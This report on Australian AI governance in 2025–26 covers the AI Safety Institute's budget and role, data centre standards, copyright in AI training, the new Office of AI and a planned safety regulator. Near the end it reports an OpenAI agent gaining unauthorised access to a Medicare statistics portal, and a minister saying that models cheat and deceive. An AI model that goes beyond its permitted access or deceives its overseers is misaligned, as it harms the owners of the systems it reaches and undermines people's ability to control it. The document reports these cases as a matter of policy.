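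In *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, Ayres said the Institute would work "in the heart of government", inside the department. That put it next to the NAIC and the staff who had designed the guardrails, and the government could set it up without new legislation. Ayres also presented it as building on Husic's work. The drawback is that DISR is trying to attract AI companies to Australia. In April 2026 it published agreements on AI opportunities with Anthropic and Microsoft, both of which make or sell the kind of system the Institute is supposed to examine.

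Ayres put the funding at $29.9 million. The Australian Government's Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook (MYEFO), the budget update of December 2025, gives $29.8 million over four years. The difference comes from rounding, because the yearly amounts of $3.6 million, $10.5 million, $7.8 million and $8.0 million add up to $29.9 million. From 2029–30 the Institute gets $7.9 million a year with no end date. (The match with the $29.9 million for AI in the 2018 budget is a coincidence.)

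This is a small budget for testing the most advanced models. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, $8 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Alexander Saeri, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Queensland, told Information Age that the Institute would need money for both staff and computing. In April 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney argued for as much as $100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations. That is more than nine times what the Institute gets in its best-funded year.

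Saeri's colleague Michael Noetel thought the Institute's leadership was one of the most important things to get right. He wanted a head who focused on frontier AI and had credibility in Silicon Valley, because the Institute would have to negotiate with companies for access to their models. The Institute is part of the Technology and Digital Policy division of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR). The department's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a table for a Senate committee, names Simon Writer as the official responsible for that division.

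The Institute began without enforcement powers. The first announcement was a little confusing on this point, because Ayres and Charlton said it would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The Plan instead described its role as supporting existing regulators, and in April 2026 the government said the Institute "will not be a regulator". It can find a dangerous flaw in a model and warn a minister, but another agency would have to act, using its existing powers. The government did not propose a dedicated AI safety regulator until November 2026, when iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported the plan.

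Researchers mostly welcomed the Institute but wanted more than advice. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales had greeted it with "Bravo!", but by early 2026 he was warning that without guardrails young people risked being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech". *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) cited his remark in its own criticism of the government. Ministers were becoming more worried too. In July Charlton said that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way" (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). Charlton called the Institute "a national testing capability".

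The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists three of the Institute's publications from the second half of 2026:

- Guidance on automated evaluation (July) deals with how to measure and compare the abilities of language models at scale. An international network of safety institutes, to which Australia belongs, developed it.
- A report on multi-agent systems (August) covers the risks when several AI systems work together, and ways to control them. The Institute engaged outside experts to produce it.
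- A study of "scalable oversight" (October) is about how people can supervise AI on work that they can't easily check themselves. The Institute commissioned it from CSIRO.

The three publications are a reasonable start for a new unit, though other people did much of the work. All are guidance or research, and none reports test results for a particular company's model. The Institute does carry out tests. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* (2025, updated August 2026), the Institute examines frontier AI in secure environments to inform the government.

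### The 2026 budget and the data centre expectations

The May 2026 budget added little to DISR's policy work on AI. Its largest item for AI development was $70 million in AI Accelerator grants (Australian Government, *Budget 2026-27*, 2026). The Accelerator is a round of an existing program, so the money may not all be new. *Federal Budget Backs AI With $70 Million Accelerator and Major Agency Trials* (Dudley-Nicholson, 2026) also reported trials of AI across government agencies.

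The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2026-27*, a summary of the measures in its portfolio, does not mention AI. *Federal Budget Analysis 2026* (2026), from the technology industry association AIIA, found no major AI strategy in the budget and only one passing reference to AI in the Treasurer's speech. The department's two-year funding for coordinating AI policy, which began in 2024, was also due to run out at about this time.

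In October 2025 Ayres said that guiding principles for approving data centres would include "requirements" to invest in renewable energy. DISR published *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* on 23 March 2026, and described meeting them as the foundation of a developer's "social licence", or public acceptance. Nine days later, in its response to the Senate, the government said it was still working with the states on "voluntary principles" and was exploring coordinated approvals for projects that followed them.

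Whether companies would follow voluntary expectations mattered because the projects could be very large. Unnamed industry sources told ABC News that Anthropic wanted 5 gigawatts of computing capacity in Australia by 2030 and 20 gigawatts in the longer term. Anthropic would not comment on the figures. Alan Finkel, a former chief scientist, said 20 gigawatts would mean increasing the country's electricity generation by about 60%. Anthropic had recognised the need for more energy supply in its agreement with the government, but the agreement was not binding. Husic made a similar objection to the government's hope that overseas AI models would reflect Australian values, telling ABC News it would melt "in the heat of big tech obstinacy" without "any legal or enforcement power".

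### Answering the Senate

The government's response to the Senate's AI inquiry also illustrates what DISR's leadership involved day to day. A Senate committee began the inquiry in March 2024 and published its final report, with 13 recommendations, that November. The government tabled its reply more than 16 months later, on 1 April 2026, after it had replaced the minister and abandoned the guardrails.

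DISR coordinated the reply but had to consult 21 other agencies, including the Department of Defence and the Australian Electoral Commission. It could write about the NAIC and the AI Safety Institute from its own work, but it had to report what the Attorney-General's Department was doing on copyright and automated decisions in government services. Questions about AI in the workplace went mainly to the employment department, and a parliamentary committee was already looking at elections.

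The reply groups the recommendations into seven themes and mostly describes work already under way, so it is hard to tell which recommendations the government accepted. Long negotiations between departments tend to produce documents like this, because departments agree more easily to descriptions of their own programs than to new commitments. DISR could only ask the other departments for text and combine it. PM&C, which took over coordination in July, was one of the 21 agencies that DISR consulted.

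## The Prime Minister's department takes over coordination, from July 2026

On 15 July 2026 Albanese opened an Office of AI inside PM&C to coordinate AI policy across government. Its main task is to design the Australian Standards for AI, binding rules that the government plans to put to Parliament in early 2027. In July the standards covered data centres and copyright. In November ministers added safety duties for the companies that build the most advanced models, and a regulator to enforce them.

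### The Office of AI

Albanese launched the Office with the speech *AI in Australia's interests*. He said AI "touches on the work of every Minister and Department" and that the government had so far responded "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". He wanted a coordinated approach, like those earlier governments took to civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s.

DISR's record supports this argument. The guardrails depended partly on laws that other ministers were responsible for, and DISR had to consult 21 agencies to answer one Senate report. PM&C runs the cabinet secretariat, so other departments have more reason to cooperate with it than with DISR. Data centres also involve the states, which control much of the planning system, and a prime minister is better placed than an industry minister to make a deal with the premiers.

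The decision partly reversed a change Albanese made in 2022, when he moved PM&C's digital taskforce and its work on AI law to DISR.

The new Office of AI's job is to "design and legislate" the standard and to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's web page *Office of AI*. It works closely with Ayres, Charlton and DISR. Ayres and Charlton had been leading the government's AI framework until then, McHugh reported in *Anthony Albanese to create new 'Office of AI' under his department's control*.

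On the ABC's 7.30 program that night, Sarah Ferguson asked whether the Office would have the final say on safety, planning and copyright. Albanese answered that these questions would be "determined in the Cabinet Room" (*Television interview*). The Office's powers therefore resemble those DISR had as lead agency. It can draft a law and press other departments to agree, but it can't overrule the Attorney-General on copyright. However, a dispute can now reach the prime minister sooner.

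Fergus Hanson heads the Office. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *PM&C Organisation Chart* (2026), dated 3 August, lists only one assistant secretary with him, Peter Good, which suggests a small team. Neither Albanese's speech nor his joint statement with Ayres and Charlton gave a budget or staff number for the Office, or mentioned moving people or programs out of DISR. In 2022, by contrast, three units had changed departments. DISR still had the AI Safety Institute in November, so the change seems to have mainly affected who runs the process.

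Few critics objected to PM&C having the job. Rintoul (2026), in *Albanese announces AI Office and national standards*, reports that the Opposition called the Office "three years too late" and that the independent MP Allegra Spender backed the plan but thought it should have come sooner. Lisa Given, an information scientist at RMIT University, welcomed stronger oversight in RMIT's *Why Australia's new office marks a turning point for AI governance*. An expert in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* thought a central office would help local companies, because "fragmented regulatory responses" had left them unsure of the rules.

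SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) reported some dissent inside Labor. In the 7.30 interview, Ferguson raised Husic's view that "social licence" meant almost nothing for a technology this powerful. Albanese replied that social licence was what companies wanted and that the government was going to regulate. He added that Husic wouldn't be familiar with the plan because it had come out of a cabinet process.

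A better reason to doubt centralisation is that an office in PM&C depends heavily on the prime minister's interest. The earlier taskforce lost its place there within months of a change of government. The Office also has to rely on DISR, where the people who test AI models work, for much of its technical knowledge.

### Data centres and the states

The standards turn the expectations that DISR published in March into legal obligations. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, a joint statement with the same title as the speech, said large data centres would have to:

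- underwrite their own new power supply, which means committing enough money for someone to build it
- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
- use less power when the grid is under strain
- be as water efficient as possible

In the speech, Albanese also promised that data centres would put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours. A solar farm averages roughly a quarter of its maximum output, so matching that use would take about 400 megawatts of solar panels. The data centre would also need batteries or another source of power at night.

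State and local governments give many of the planning approvals for these projects. Albanese worried that companies would play the states off against each other, as sporting event organisers do when seeking bigger incentives. He therefore took the plan to National Cabinet, where he meets with the premiers and chief ministers, on 26 August. National Cabinet agreed that the federal and state governments would develop "consistent mandatory standards" for energy, water and land use. The federal law would "complement, not duplicate" state planning processes, so developers would still need the usual state approvals.

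Queensland and the Northern Territory were the hardest to persuade, because their governments own much of the electricity system. After the meeting, Albanese said in *Press conference* that the federal government could legislate anyway under the corporations power, the part of the Constitution that lets Parliament make laws about companies. But according to Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, a note from the law firm Clayton Utz, the federal government had earlier wanted data centres to run only on renewables, and gave this up at the request of Queensland and the Territory.

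This was a substantial concession. In July Albanese had said data centres would have to build new renewable generation, but after August a Queensland data centre might be able to meet the standard with gas. However, Mansour and colleagues were not sure that the federal government could override unwilling states, although the energy minister, Chris Bowen, had claimed it could. A long court case would have delayed the rules for everyone.

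Much of the detail was undecided, including how large a data centre must be before the standards apply. The rules on land use were the least developed. Mansour and colleagues thought a company that did not comply with the energy rules would probably be unable to get the grid connection agreement it needed. Albanese expected to have draft legislation by the end of 2026.

### Who does what in late 2026

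The Office coordinates a large group of departments and regulators, most of which kept the responsibilities they already had.

| Body | Main responsibility for AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PM&C | Coordinates policy and designs the Australian Standards for AI, through the Office of AI | Preparing the 2027 legislation |
| DISR, including the NAIC and the AI Safety Institute | Develops the AI industry, helps organisations adopt AI and assesses advanced models | Testing frontier models |
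| Department of Finance and Digital Transformation Agency | Guide the government's own use of AI | The GovAI program for public servants |
| Attorney-General's Department | Looks after privacy and copyright law | Consulting on the use of creative work to train AI |
| Department of Home Affairs | Sets national security policy on AI and protective security policy for agencies | Advice to agencies on frontier AI |
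| Treasury | Looks after consumer law and AI's role in productivity | Reviewing whether consumer law can deal with AI |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Gives technical advice on cybersecurity | The "Essential Eight" security measures |
| eSafety Commissioner | Enforces online safety law | The ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which is not specific to AI |
| Sector regulators | Apply existing laws in their own fields | The medicines regulator's checks on diagnostic software |

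Several other ministers also have roles. In July the employment minister was consulting employers and unions about AI at work, the education minister was discussing AI in schools with the states, and the communications minister was designing a "digital duty of care" for online platforms.

The departments often work together on a single project. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing released under freedom of information law, lists five bodies that developed the plan for AI in the public service: Finance, the Digital Transformation Agency, the Australian Public Service Commission, DISR and PM&C. Finance expected the next trial of GovAI to have up to 20,000 participants.

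Security works in a similar way. In a 2026 advisory, Home Affairs told agencies to fix basic weaknesses first and said they did not need the most advanced AI models to protect themselves. It referred them to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, for technical measures (iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*).

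### An example: copyright in AI training

An AI company that trains a model on Australian novels in an Australian data centre has to copy the books, so it needs either permission from the copyright owners or an exception in the law. AI companies have asked for an exception for text and data mining, which means copying large amounts of material so that software can analyse it. The government has consistently refused, according to AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026).

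The Attorney-General is responsible for copyright law and has been running the consultation with artists and AI companies. DISR is interested in the same question because it wants AI investment. Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework* noted that Anthropic has reportedly warned that its plans for Australia depend on clarity about copyright. The Office of AI has to bring the two sides together, and its task includes both "strong copyright protections" and more AI training in Australia. Cabinet then decides, and Parliament has to pass any change to the law. After that, copyright owners would normally have to enforce their rights themselves, in court if necessary.

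Albanese left cabinet little room to compromise. In July he said that artists must control whether companies train AI on their work, and at what price, and that "anything less, is theft". When Ferguson asked whether companies such as Anthropic would have to negotiate with every rights holder, he said "that's exactly right". He pointed out that negotiation would be easier in music because a few large companies hold most of the rights. It is harder for books and journalism because the rights are more scattered.

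Anthropic was reportedly willing to pay into a pool of funds if it could easily make deals with many copyright owners at once. An organisation could sell licences on behalf of thousands of authors and divide the money among them. But authors in such a scheme would usually accept a common price, which would give them less control than Albanese promised. Those who wanted to refuse altogether would need a way to opt out.

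The question was still open in November. So (2026) reports in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* that Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, called the existing licensing arrangements the first and main barrier to training models in Australia. National Cabinet's August statement had mentioned "conditions associated with delivering AI training", but lawyers at Clayton Utz could not tell what this meant.

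### The planned safety regulator

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself) gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a generic public inbox. Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government ordered a rapid review.

On 10 November he announced that the Australian Standards for AI would include safety and security duties, with a dedicated regulator to enforce them. So lists six duties for AI companies:

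- Keep security controls in place while developing a model and after releasing it.
- Identify the major risks of their models and reduce them.
- Tell the government about cybersecurity incidents.
- Allow independent assessment of their models.
- Publish a safety and security framework and keep to it.
- Adapt as standards and technology change.

The duties would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story published by the American network ABC News. Companies would also have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. If this duty had existed in June, OpenAI could have faced a penalty for waiting until September to report. The government promised "significant penalties" but did not give amounts.

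Several of the plan's duties resemble Husic's guardrails, which the government abandoned in 2025. But the guardrails also covered high-risk uses of AI, while the new duties apply only to frontier companies. A bank that uses ordinary software to reject loan applications would have no new duty to test it for bias.

The duty to adapt partly addresses the ministers' worry in 2025 that rules for AI would soon be out of date. The government had no clear example of a gap in the law when it dropped the guardrails, but the June incident gave it one.

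The review made 18 recommendations. The government said it had accepted them all and begun to carry them out, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government published the recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

One recommendation was to "consider options" for changing the criminal law, so accepting it does not commit the government to a new offence. The options include criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the new rules, and a "failure to prevent" offence. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers without being told to, prosecutors might not be able to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in. Under a "failure to prevent" offence, they would instead need to show that the company was responsible for developing the model and had not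 taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

It was unclear whether the June breach had broken any Australian law. When reporters asked whether this was why OpenAI had avoided charges, Albanese did not answer directly. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Neither So nor the American ABC News names the department that will house the regulator. The choice matters because DISR has the technical staff but is also trying to attract the companies the regulator would supervise. Home Affairs knows more about security and has less to gain from a new data centre. The government could also create a separate agency, as it did in 2015 with the eSafety Commissioner.

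Whichever it chooses, the AI Safety Institute will stay involved. Officials said the Institute would carry out the independent safety assessments, and the regulator would penalise companies that refused them. This would strengthen the Institute considerably, because it would no longer have to persuade companies to let it examine their models.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people to do the testing. Money may be a problem too, because the Institute's funding is due to fall in 2027–28, which would be the new law's first full financial year if Parliament passes it on schedule.
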